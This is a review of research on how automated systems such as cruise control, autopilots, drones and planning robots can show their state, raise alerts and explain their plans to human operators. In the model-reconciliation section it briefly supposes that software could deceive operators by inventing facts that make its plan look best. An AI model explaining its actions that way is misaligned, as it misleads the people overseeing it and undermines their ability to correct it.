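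A designer can solve this by splitting the mode on the display or by changing how the machine works, and Eom and Lee tried both. Their five-mode display gave armed, cancelled and override (when the driver presses the accelerator) separate labels. Their three-mode version removed the armed state, so the main button started speed control at once and pressing either pedal cancelled it. Both designs passed the check, while a conventional four-mode display included for comparison failed it. Forty drivers used all three designs in a simulator. After each of ten events, the experimenter covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered it and asked again.

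Drivers named the wrong mode in 13 percent of answers with five modes, 12 percent with four and 3 percent with three. The five-mode display passed the check but did no better than the one that failed. The check can find missing information, but it doesn't test whether people will read the information correctly or remember what it means. With five modes, drivers mistook the armed state for the cancelled one more often after looking at the display (26 percent of cases) than before (11 percent). Eom and Lee attributed this to similar orange and red lettering and to drivers' poor grasp of how the two states differed.

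Eom and Lee's tables separate the mistakes by type, and this breakdown makes the three-mode result less reassuring. Before looking at the display, drivers wrongly thought that cruise control was active in 12 of 400 answers with four modes and 13 of 400 with three, so the redesign did not reduce the more dangerous mistake. It removed confusion between states that no longer existed, and it cut the opposite mistake, thinking that an active system was inactive, from 27 answers to 4. After looking at the display, drivers made the dangerous mistake in only one answer with four modes and four answers with three. These numbers are small, but they are not visible in the overall error rate. All 40 drivers preferred the three-mode version.

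### Does showing more improve understanding?

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the transparency model with 45 students. Each student watched a simulated robot vehicle travel six routes with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it along the way. One group of 15 saw icons for four of the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications. Each icon changed from green to yellow or red as the resource ran down. A second group also saw coloured zones where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might harm the robot, or where conditions would help it. The third group saw all of this plus the resource levels expected at the end of the route, and the zones varied in opacity to show whether the information about them was certain.

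Trust rose only in the group that saw the zones without the forecasts, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77. It fell slightly in the other two groups. The difference in how trust changed across the groups was just significant (p = 0.045), but no comparison between individual groups was significant, and a different trust scale showed no effect.

The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent on four questions that all of them could answer from their displays. A combined statistical test showed a difference somewhere among these answers, but follow-up tests did not show where. The researchers' summary reports no significant differences in awareness.

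The groups differed much more when asked why a resource had gone down. The two groups that could see the zones scored 86 and 79 percent. The third group saw only the icons, which did not show the cause, so the right answer for them was "I don't know", and they scored only 31 percent. Most of these students apparently guessed at a cause, much as the drone's operator settles on the rain. The researchers left this question out of the three-way comparison because they thought it unfair, and people will naturally do better when only their display contains the answer. Still, the low score suggests that operators may guess at a cause when the display doesn't show one.

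The experiment provided little evidence about the value of the forecasts, because none of the eight questions in its results was directly about what would happen next. The students also only watched the robot, so the study could not show whether a better answer would have led to a better intervention.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, measured how drivers responded to two interfaces. Forty drivers attended three weekly sessions in a simulated car. The car steered and kept its distance, but the drivers were responsible for monitoring it. One group had a basic display that showed which functions were on. The other group also saw a cloud on the instrument panel when the automation approached a limit, at first medium-sized and yellow, then large and red. An icon and a short text gave the cause and the action to take, such as slowing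 down for a sharp bend. This group also heard sounds when control passed back to them, and felt the steering wheel vibrate and change stiffness.

The drivers then rated 12 statements about how the automation worked, and the researchers scored each rating from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right). The group with the cloud did better on two statements, scoring 6.2 against 4.3 on whether the automation could handle any bend, and 3.8 against 2.0 on whether the car could brake to match any vehicle ahead. On the braking statement, even the better-informed drivers leaned towards the wrong answer. With 12 statements to compare, one of these differences could easily be due to chance.

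When the automation stopped steering, the group with the cloud kept closer to the centre of the lane than the other group only in fog, averaging about 0.30 metres from the centre compared with 0.43. (One sentence in the results swaps these averages between the groups, but the table agrees with the researchers' conclusion.) In bends and traffic jams, the drivers with the cloud knew more about the automation's limits but drove no better than the others. Their trust still rose more, by a median of one point on a ten-point scale compared with zero for the others. Because the cloud was combined with sounds and vibration, the study cannot show which of them caused any of these effects.

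### Showing why the system recommends something

Operators also need reasons when the system only gives advice. *Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues) reviews a series of NASA experiments on ground staff who would help airline pilots in difficulty. The staff used a planning tool that ranked airports for diverting aircraft. One participant in an early trial was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and so relied more on personal judgement.

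NASA responded with a set of teaming features, which Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested with four dispatchers and two pilots in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. The operator chose one of 13 "plays", such as a medical emergency, and a checklist showed which tasks belonged to the operator and which to the automation. A table then compared the suggested airports in familiar units, such as nautical miles, instead of abstract scores. Sliders showed the weight of each factor, and the operator could move them and ask for a new ranking.

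In one example involving a sick passenger, the tool ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer, so an operator who saw only the ranking might well have thought the tool was wrong. The table showed that Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport, while Denver's was further away. The sliders showed that the tool had given medical care and arrival time more weight than other factors. An operator who thought arrival time should count even more could change its weight, so the display let operators correct either their own beliefs or the tool's priorities.

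Each participant worked two 50-minute sessions, one with the teaming features and one without, and followed up to 30 aircraft with about six diversions per session. All six participants preferred having the features. They were also more confident that they had chosen appropriate diversions, averaging 7.8 on a nine-point scale with the features and 6.3 without. They rated the tool's own recommendations higher with the features, but the difference was not significant. Even the station without the features showed some of the tool's reasoning for the selected airport, so the study compared less transparency with more.

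These ratings do not show that the participants chose better airports, and persuasive reasons may make people complacent. NASA later put the features on a tablet in a simulated cockpit, where 12 airline pilots flew three short scenarios with them and three without. They preferred having the features, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of situation awareness or trust.

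### Who makes the switch

A display may matter less when operators approve each change of mode themselves. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators on a simple simulator. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the automation either took over a task (a forced handoff) or lit a switch to suggest that the aviator hand it over (a voluntary handoff). When the estimate fell too low, the software returned tasks in the same two ways.

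The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let pilots partly adjust how the automation made its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches. Every pilot used each of the four combinations for ten minutes and answered SAGAT questions during the sessions.

On questions about comprehension, such as which tasks had recently been automated, voluntary handoffs gave better scores with both displays:

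| Display | Voluntary handoff | Forced handoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opaque | 85% | 70% |
| Transparent | 82% | 57% |

Pilots often overlook changes they did not command, but a pilot who has just approved a change has a reason to remember it. The panel did not make up for a forced handoff, and pilots who had both scored lowest. However, asking for approval adds a decision when the pilot is already busy, and it cannot protect a pilot who does not respond.

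In Vogl and colleagues' table of averages, pilots scored higher on projection questions with the transparent display (72 and 54 percent) than with the opaque one (21 and 36 percent), yet the paper concludes that they did better with the opaque display. The scores may not be a good measure of how well pilots could predict what the automation would do, because the paper's example of a projection question asks how many seconds remain until the next workload prompt. A pilot could answer that correctly without knowing which task the automation will take over next.

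### Words or pictures

Once designers know which facts to show, they have to decide how to show them. Chen and colleagues discuss ecological interface design, which shows abstract quantities as visible properties. For example, the size of an icon can represent the time a vehicle needs to reach its target. Operators can take in such a picture faster than a sentence. Graphics suit positions, amounts and comparisons, but are worse at expressing causes and conditions. On the drone's map, an unlabelled shaded block could be a closure or a storm, and there is no obvious way to draw "will fly home if the closure lasts beyond 14:30".

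Operators also have to learn what the graphics mean. On the squad robot's display, a zone's colour showed whether it was a danger or a benefit, but the triangles and circles around it had no meaning. On Eom and Lee's displays, a set speed appeared in the cancelled mode but not in the armed mode, and some drivers did not realise that the set speed's presence was related to the mode. A written label can avoid this problem if it describes the operator's task, but a label can also be as obscure as a symbol, as HOLD was on flight 214.

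Based on their results, Monsaingeon and colleagues recommend text and icons for teaching drivers about limits, and simple shapes and colours for guiding their actions. Before a bend, the text and icon stayed on the panel for about 20 seconds. Drivers who saw them looked at the panel more and learned more about the limit than the group with the basic display, but steered no better. In fog, the information appeared for about three seconds. Drivers who saw it looked at the panel no more than the other group but steered better, perhaps because they saw the coloured cloud out of the corner of an eye.

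The sounds and the vibrating steering wheel could equally explain the better steering. None of these experiments gave one group a fact in words and another the same fact as a picture, so we can't compare the two from their results. With the drone, researchers could show some operators the sentence "Airspace closed until 14:20" and others a shaded block with a clock counting down to 14:20, then ask both groups when the drone will return.

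### Clutter and workload

Everything on a display competes for attention, so an operator who has to search a crowded panel may understand less than one with a sparse panel. The experiments give this objection some support, but their results differ:

| Study | Effect of the fuller display on workload |
|---|---|
| Monsaingeon and colleagues, car | Higher: 21.6 against 16.2 on a scale of 0 to 60 |
| Boyce and colleagues, squad robot | No significant difference: 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, from the sparsest display to the fullest |
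| Battiste and colleagues, ground station | Lower, in both ratings and eye-tracking data |
| Battiste and colleagues, cockpit | No difference in ratings |
| Vogl and colleagues, aviators | Higher, according to their analysis |

The last result is doubtful because it conflicts with the study's published averages. The aviators' own ratings averaged about 61 out of 100 with both displays. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened less with the transparent display, and their multitasking scores were better. Boyce and colleagues' result is also weak evidence that extra information is harmless, because groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest increase.

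The results may be mixed because some displays save the operator work while others add to it. NASA's table brought together facts that a dispatcher would otherwise have had to collect from several sources. The car's cloud gave drivers something to watch in addition to the road. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but designers can still ask what each item on a display will save the operator from having to look up, calculate or remember.

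Higher workload is not always harmful. Supervising a reliable machine can demand so little that the operator's attention drifts, and Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that a slightly more demanding display might keep drivers engaged. In their study, workload was low with both displays and fell with practice.

Vogl and colleagues recommend an opaque display by default, with more information available on demand or during particular phases of a flight. This would reduce clutter, but it would not correct a silent mismatch. The driver whose radar is dirty would not open a panel to check whether cruise control is still active. The current state therefore needs to be always visible, while reasons and forecasts can appear when the system changes what it is doing. On the drone's display, the shaded block and the return time could appear when the drone leaves its planned route and disappear when it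 rejoins it. That would keep the map clear for most of the flight, but an operator looking at another screen would still miss the change unless something interrupted them. Operators also learn to ignore a system that interrupts too often.

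## When should the system interrupt with an alert, and what should the alert say?

A driver who doesn't know that dirt is covering her cruise control's radar has no reason to check the system. An alert therefore has to get her attention, tell her what differs from what she expects, show how soon she must act, and point to the evidence or the action, which here is pressing the brake pedal. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for makers of large aircraft, describes the purpose of alerts in much the same way. It adds that an alert's success depends on every step from the sensor that triggers it to its final form, so good wording can't make up for an alert that comes too late or too often.

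### Why most alerts can be false

A detector triggers an alert when a measurement, such as how far the radar's readings depart from normal, passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. The share of alerts that are genuine also depends on how common faults are.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 hours. The detector catches 95 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of fault-free hours. In 100,000 hours there are 100 hours with a fault, and the detector catches 95 of them. In the other 99,900 hours it gives 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, about 9 percent, are genuine. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value:

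positive predictive value = genuine alerts ÷ (genuine alerts + false alarms)

The table compares this detector with invented figures for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Even with the high threshold, most alerts are false, and the detector now misses 20 faults. A designer can sometimes do better by limiting when the detector runs. If the middle detector runs only in conditions where a fault is present in 1 of 10 hours, such as driving on muddy roads, 91 percent of its alerts are genuine. However, the operator then gets no alerts about faults in other conditions.

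A detector can still be worth having when only 9 percent of its alerts are genuine. It gives between ten and eleven false alarms for each genuine alert, so checking every alert is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than about 11 needless checks. A car failing to brake does far more harm than that. But operators judge a detector by the alerts they have seen, and if alerts are independent, the first ten will all be false for about two operators in five.

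Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, call the result the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people come to ignore even correct alerts. Earlier research they cite found that operators act on fewer alerts as the positive predictive value falls. If an operator checks one alert in five and can't tell which are genuine, the middle detector leads them to only 19 of the 100 faults. The high threshold would lead them to 80 if they checked every alert. A more sensitive detector can therefore make the operator less likely to find a fault.

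The FAA warns of the same effect in cockpits and adds that false and unnecessary alerts increase workload. Designers can remove some of these alerts without losing useful detection. For example, the crew may not need to know when one of a system's several sensors fails.

### Telling operators how much an alert is worth

A designer can use two thresholds. The detector could show "fault probable" when a reading passes the high threshold in the table and "fault possible" when it passes only the middle one. About 44 percent of the "probable" alerts would be genuine, compared with 1.6 percent of the "possible" alerts (15 of 914). Operators could respond to a "probable" alert at once and check a "possible" one when they had time. They might still come to ignore the "possible" alerts, including the 15 genuine ones, but they would have less reason to ignore the "probable" ones.

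These likelihood alerts depend on the designer's estimate of how common faults are. If faults are ten times rarer than estimated, only about 7 percent of the "probable" alerts will be genuine. An alert may also have to show urgency as well as likelihood, because a possible engine fire needs a faster response than a reading light that has certainly failed.

Operators can also benefit from knowing whether a detector tends to miss faults or raise false alarms. When the alert threshold is low, silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong, but an alert is weak evidence of a fault. Raising the threshold makes an alert stronger evidence of a fault and silence less reassuring.

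Knocton and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure with 70 university students, who looked at sonar images of the seabed and clicked where they saw a mine. In two blocks of 100 images, an automatic detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right about 83 percent of the images in both blocks, but the researchers changed the balance between its two kinds of error:

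| Detector setting | Mines found, of 50 | False alarms, in 50 images without a mine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Few false alarms | 39 | 6 |
| Many false alarms | 45 | 12 |

The researchers told only one group about the setting before each block. The uninformed students reported mines more readily when the detector gave more false alarms, although mines were no more common. The informed students were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings. They also trusted the detector more but were not significantly better at telling mines from other objects.

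The detector itself brought no measurable benefit either. After some practice, the students judged 84 percent of the images correctly without it and 81 to 82 percent with it. The detector alone would have scored 83 percent. Higher trust in it is therefore hardly evidence of better understanding.

The disclosure may have confused the students. The published script gives the false-alarm rate as 12 or 24 percent of "the trials", but those were percentages of the images without a mine, so the rates across all images were half as high. As printed, the script also pairs the high false-alarm setting with "fewer" detected mines, when that setting found more. If the students heard this wording, the researchers misinformed them about which setting missed more mines.

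Knocton and colleagues suggest instead telling operators the positive predictive value, the probability that an alert is genuine, which is what an operator has to judge. In their study, 87 percent of the rectangles marked a real mine under one setting and 79 percent under the other. The detector the students used was usually right, so the study didn't test whether disclosing this value would keep operators attentive to one that is usually wrong.

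### Ranking alerts and announcing interruptions

Genuine alerts can also be too numerous. According to a digest of cockpit guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013), a cockpit can have an unacceptable number of sounds even when every sound follows a consistent scheme.

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to limit the number of alerts in a system for supervising several rescue drones. Essential alerts always appear. The others have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only while the total stays below a limit. Both the operator and the software can change the priorities during a mission. The paper presents this as a design and does not report how it affects operators. A low-priority alert could disappear just when the operator is busiest, so an unexpected change of route should probably count as essential.

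Grouping related alerts reduces their number without hiding any. If five drones turn away from the same closed airspace, a single alert such as "5 drones avoiding closed airspace until 14:20" also shows that the turns share a cause, whereas five separate alerts might look like five faults. A sixth drone that turns for another reason needs its own alert.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, tested whether software should decide where an operator looks next. Twelve people each used three versions of the controls to direct eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. In one version they chose which robot to attend to, in another the software highlighted suggestions, and in the third a "Next" button took them to the robot the software ranked highest.

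The average scores did not differ significantly, though with 12 people the study could have missed a real difference. Participants rated their workload lowest with the "Next" button, but eight of the 12 liked that version least. With the button, participants also spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not picked. An alert that sends an operator to a problem without giving the reason could cause a similar delay. Eight participants preferred the suggestions, and several said these drew their attention to robots they might have missed.

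The ranking came from a model of how people and robots had behaved in an earlier study. Before the second study, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive. This cut the time for one task from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the model's predictions inaccurate. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' attention but leave the decision to the operators.

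A system can also announce an interruption and let the operator decide when to deal with it. In *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management*, Ho, Nikolic and Sarter asked 32 students to direct simulated air traffic. A red box occasionally announced a second task, counting fast pulses of light, sound or vibration. Urgent tasks began as soon as the student responded to the box, and the others could wait up to two minutes. One group automatically saw the type of task, its urgency and the time left, while the other had to click to see these details.

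When a task could wait, students waited 22.4 seconds on average before counting lights, compared with about 15 seconds for sounds and vibrations, probably because the lights and the traffic display both needed visual attention. In the group that had to click for details, students made 61 percent of their requests within two seconds of noticing the box, so they evidently wanted the information.

Ho and colleagues conclude that describing a pending task helps people manage interruptions, but their results support this only weakly. The group that had to click for details counted more accurately on tasks that could wait than on urgent ones, while the group that saw details automatically did about equally well on both. That difference in pattern was significant (p = 0.037). But the two groups did not differ significantly on the urgent tasks, where the group that had to click should have done worse.

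Counting pulses also has little to do with correcting a false belief. Still, a notice such as "Route decision needed by 14:14, takes about 20 seconds" would let a drone operator finish their current task first. The driver with the blocked radar has no time to schedule anything, so her alert must contain the correction itself.

### An alarm, a state or a gap

An alert can be a bare alarm, a description of the system's state, or a description of how that state differs from the operator's last command. The table shows what each might look like in three cases.

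| Case | Bare alarm | State | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with blocked radar | Chime | "Cruise control waiting" | "110 km/h set, but cruise control is off. Brake yourself" |
| Flight 214 | Chime | "HOLD" | "137 knots selected, but autothrottle is not controlling speed" |
| Power-line drone | Chime | "Detour" | "Pylon 31 ordered, but drone is leaving the line until 14:20. Airspace closed" |

An alarm without an explanation is quick, but it leaves the operator to find the cause. Airbus aircraft sound a "triple-click" when the autopilot changes mode without a command, according to a joint policy of the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and its US, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts. The clicks prompt pilots to look at the mode display, so they can only help as much as that display does. On flight 214, a sound would have drawn the pilots' attention to the word HOLD.

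An alert that names the state spares the operator this search, but the operator still has to remember the command and notice the conflict. The gap alert shows the command and the state side by side, so it is harder to misread as consistent with a false belief. Researchers could test this by giving each of three groups of drone operators a different one of the three alerts for the same change of route, then asking where the drone will go next. A fourth group should see the state and the reason without the command, so that researchers can tell whether any benefit of the gap alert comes from the reason alone.

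A system needs only correct information about itself to report its state, but to point out a gap between that state and what the operator expects, it also has to infer which command is still in force, what the operator wanted the command to do and whether the operator already knows about the change. The software can read the command from a log, but the operator's purpose is harder to establish. The pilot of flight 214 dialled in 137 knots because he expected the autothrottle to keep that speed, but a pilot who meant to control the speed by hand might dial in the same number as a reminder.

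Cleland-Huang and colleagues argue that a system needs data about its operator as well as itself, including the operator's goals, instructions, workload and response times. It could collect this data from the controls or an eye tracker. Their system explains a drone's decisions with templates that combine an event, an action and a reason. For example, a drone might report that it met mist and flew 8 metres lower because visibility was limited. The templates don't include the operator's command, so the operator has to compare it with the drone's action.

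If the software wrongly infers that the operator missed a change, its alert is a nuisance and makes the next one easier to ignore. If it assumes the operator noticed the change just because they looked at the display, it gives no alert and the operator's false belief continues. The software may also compare the drone's action with an order that the operator has since cancelled by radio. It would then report a conflict that does not exist, and the operator might "correct" a drone that is doing what they want.

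Designers can limit the damage by wording the alert as facts the operator can check. For example, "137 knots selected, but autothrottle is not controlling speed" is true whatever the pilot intended, whereas "You think the autothrottle is controlling speed" may be false and suggests that the mistake is the pilot's.

Sometimes the machine has made the mistake. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying near a river. Reflections from the water make its altitude readings jump, which triggers an automatic landing. The operator orders it to climb, the automation takes over again, and the cycle repeats. They compare this with the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in which software acting on a wrong angle reading pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Software can detect such a cycle from the alternating commands, without guessing what the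 operator believes. An alert such as "Climb ordered, but drone is landing. Altitude readings unstable" would point the operator to the faulty sensor. Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose breaking the cycle by reducing the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

### The rules for large aircraft

The US rule on cockpit alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011. It replaced a rule from 1977 that, as the FAA explained at the time, prescribed separate coloured lights. EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1322, dates from June 2011, and the two agencies harmonised their texts. Both sort alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and respond to it:

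| Class | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Yes, but not immediately | Possibly, later | Any except red or green | Normally one |

The two senses can be any two of sight, hearing and touch, so a red light with a tone qualifies, but two lights do not. The use of a single sense for advisories comes from the FAA's guidance, which is not mandatory and describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule.

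The guidance also says that when several alerts occur at once, time-critical warnings should normally come first, then other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. A time-critical warning, such as one that the aircraft is approaching the ground, needs its own voice message or tone, or both, and its own visual or tactile signal for each pilot. With a general alarm, the crew would lose time looking elsewhere to find out what it meant.

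The rule also requires every alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do, and to disappear when the condition ends. Manufacturers must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. They must also give crews a way to silence a faulty alert, using a control that a pilot can't operate by accident or out of habit. When a crew suppresses an alert, the cockpit must show clearly that it has been suppressed.

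The agencies have applied the shared text differently. Their joint policy settles one of the disputed cases, the loss of guidance during an instrument approach. EASA and the other agencies agreed that the crew must know about the loss immediately, but concluded that the rules do not require a warning, because the right response depends on height, weather and the type of failure, and may not be immediate. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes updating the European rule and its guidance.

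These rules don't cover mode confusion well. The FAA's guidance reserves alerts for "non-normal" conditions and events that the crew needs to know about. The falling airspeed on flight 214 was non-normal, but HOLD was a normal mode. An alerting system built around faults would react to the falling airspeed that resulted from the pilot's false belief, but it might never react to the mode the pilot had misunderstood.

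Other rules cover part of this gap. The agencies read an older European rule for certain low-visibility approaches as requiring an alert when the autopilot changes mode without a command, though EASA has since changed that rule. An earlier wording of the broader European rule on cockpit equipment, since revised, appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. It required equipment to behave predictably and to make crews aware of the effects of their own actions when safety depends on it. That requirement fits the error on flight 214 more closely, because the pilot himself caused the switch to HOLD.

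## How can a system choose the explanation that corrects the operator's belief?

An alert can tell an operator that a drone has left its route without explaining the new route. The software chose that route using many facts about the map, the weather and the battery, most of which the operator probably already knows. A useful explanation covers the few that the operator has wrong. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, calculate which facts to explain using a method called model reconciliation.

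### Correcting the beliefs that make a plan look wrong

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from two models of the same task. The system's model contains the current situation, the goal and the available actions, with the cost, conditions and effects of each action. The operator's model contains the operator's beliefs about the same things. The operator needs an explanation when the system's plan has the lowest cost in the system's model but not in the operator's.

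Suppose a robot can reach a building by three routes:

| Route | Cost | What the operator believes | What the robot's map shows |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 4 | Open | Blocked |
| B | 7 | Open | Open |
| C | 5 | Closed | Open, but too steep for the robot |

The operator expects the robot to take A, and it takes B. If C(plan, model) is the cost of a plan in a given model, and C*(model) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model, then:

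C(B, robot's model) = C*(robot's model) = 7

C(B, operator's model) = 7, but C*(operator's model) = 4

The two models differ on three facts: A is blocked, C is open, and C is too steep. An explanation is a set of corrections chosen from these differences. It is complete if B is the best route in the operator's model once the operator has accepted the corrections:

C(B, corrected model) = C*(corrected model)

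The robot could send every difference between the two models, but on a real map that list may be long. It could instead send only the differences that concern its own plan. Here it would then send nothing, because both models agree about B.

Each correction has to be true in the system's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, software could deceive people by inventing facts that make its plan look best. But the system's model can itself be out of date, so it helps to show the source, as with the drone's airspace notice. For example, the system could say "A is blocked, camera image from 14:05".

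### The shortest explanation and one that lasts

A minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. For the robot, it is "A is blocked". The operator already thinks C is closed, so this correction leaves B as the only route.

This explanation works only because the operator is wrong about C. If a colleague reports that C is open, the operator will expect the robot to take C at a cost of 5, and may order it up a slope it can't climb. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the shortest explanation that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the operator learns about later. In this example, it is "A is blocked, and C is too steep". The table shows why both facts are needed.

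| Corrections the operator has accepted | Best route in the operator's model |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| A is blocked | **B** |
| C is open | A |
| C is too steep | A |
| C is open, C is too steep | A |
| A is blocked, C is open | C |
| A is blocked, C is too steep | **B** |
| All three | **B** |

To find the minimally complete explanation, the software starts from the operator's model and tries each correction alone, then each pair, and so on, working out the best plan each time. It stops at the first set of corrections that makes the system's plan the best one. In this case, that set contains a single correction.

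The search for the monotonic explanation starts from the system's model, which includes all three corrections, and tests which ones it can leave out. Without "C is open", B still looks best. Leaving out "A is blocked" makes A look best, and leaving out "C is too steep" makes C look best, so the explanation must contain both. The search can skip any larger omission that includes either of them. For example, leaving out both facts about C would make B look best, but C would look best once the operator learned that it was open.

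The guarantee covers only facts in the system's model. If the operator hears a false rumour about a fourth route that costs 6, B will look wrong again.

These searches can be slow, because ten differences give 1,024 possible sets of corrections. When Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search for minimally complete explanations on four standard block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A faster, approximate method usually found explanations of the same length, but on two delivery problems it returned three corrections where five were necessary. Explanations were shortened more for the block problems, which needed only two or three of ten corrections, than for the delivery problems, which needed four or all of five.

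Several explanations can be equally short. If both a fallen tree and a collapsed bridge block route A, mentioning either one is enough. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value such equivalent corrections differently, so a system can't choose between them just by counting corrections.

### What people made of the explanations

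*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some paths, and others have opened.

In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve only had to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can produce such explanations, but the experiment doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. Participants were less sure that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some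 added notes comparing the route's cost with that of a particular alternative.

In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own map and judged whether it was the best route or just a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation marked the minimally complete set of changes, all the changes, or only those that concerned the route.

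Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. But with the minimally complete and full explanations, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so participants who simply believed the robot would also have been right. The explanations limited to the route itself are better evidence that participants understood what they were told, because on a few maps these explanations could show only that the route was workable, and participants generally recognised that too.

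The experiment also had no comparison group that went without explanations, and none of the routes was impassable, so we can't tell from the results whether an explanation would help a commander catch the robot's mistakes. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but we can learn little from this because the robot gave them no reason to distrust it. The researchers left monotonic explanations for later work, although these matter most on a long mission where the commander keeps learning new facts.

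A robot can avoid explaining itself by taking the route the commander expects, but in the experiment those routes had a higher plan cost. The robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the routes that looked best on the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed none. Participants still asked for an explanation of those expected routes about a third of the time. The theory assumes that an operator can work out the best plan as well as the software can, but these participants were evidently not sure they had found it.

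### How can the system find out what the operator believes?

In the rescue experiments, the researchers knew what the commander believed because they had supplied the map. In practice, the system has to estimate what the operator believes. If it wrongly assumes that the operator thinks C is closed, it will choose "A is blocked" and leave out the fact the operator needs. The original theory assumed the system had the operator's model, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) lists later methods that drop this assumption.

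The system can look for an explanation that works for every belief the operator might plausibly hold. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, describes a search for the smallest set of corrections that does this. If the robot cannot tell whether the operator thinks C is open or closed, "A is blocked, and C is too steep" works in both cases. But the explanation tends to get longer as the system has to allow for more beliefs.

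The system can ask the operator questions to narrow down what they might believe. A single question, such as "Is C open on your map?", would be enough to choose between the robot's two explanations, but *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) warns that identifying a user's whole model this way could take a large number of questions. Questions also interrupt the operator and can reveal the answer, since an operator who hears "Do you know whether A is blocked?" will suspect that it is. The paper proposes training, in advance, a model that stands in for users' mental models and predicts how an explanation will affect the people who receive it. The operator then doesn't have to answer the questions, but the trained model may fit a typical user better than the one on duty.

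A system can also infer an operator's beliefs from logged commands. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents an algorithm that does this using tasks whose goal is known. It assumes that people tend to choose actions that would work well if the machine behaved as they believe it does, and then looks for the beliefs that make the logged actions most likely. For example, a driver who keeps braking too late may believe that the vehicle stops sooner than it does. In a computer game, the estimated beliefs explained players' actions better than the game's real rules did. The software then helped players by converting their commands into ones that had the effect they expected, which adapts the machine to the belief instead of correcting it.

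This method depends on knowing what the operator wants, since a driver may also brake late because she is in a hurry. It needs many commands too, and someone who supervises a reliable machine gives few.

A conversation can reveal beliefs without a separate test. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) describes Persona, which keeps a probabilistic estimate of the user's beliefs and updates it from dialogue by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot gives equal odds to the operator thinking that C is open or closed, and the operator asks, "Why not take C?" If 60 percent of operators who think C is open would ask this, and only 5 percent of those who think it is closed, then:

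probability that the operator thinks C is open = (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92%

The estimate's accuracy depends on these assumed percentages. If 30 percent of operators who think C is closed would ask the same question out of curiosity, the probability falls to 67 percent. Persona outperformed earlier methods of the same type on dialogues collected from human participants.

### Answering "why" questions

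An operator who asks a "why" question also identifies the alternative they have in mind, so the answer can be shorter. The system can answer "Why not A?" with "A is blocked" and "Why not C?" with "C is too steep", without modeling everything else the operator believes.

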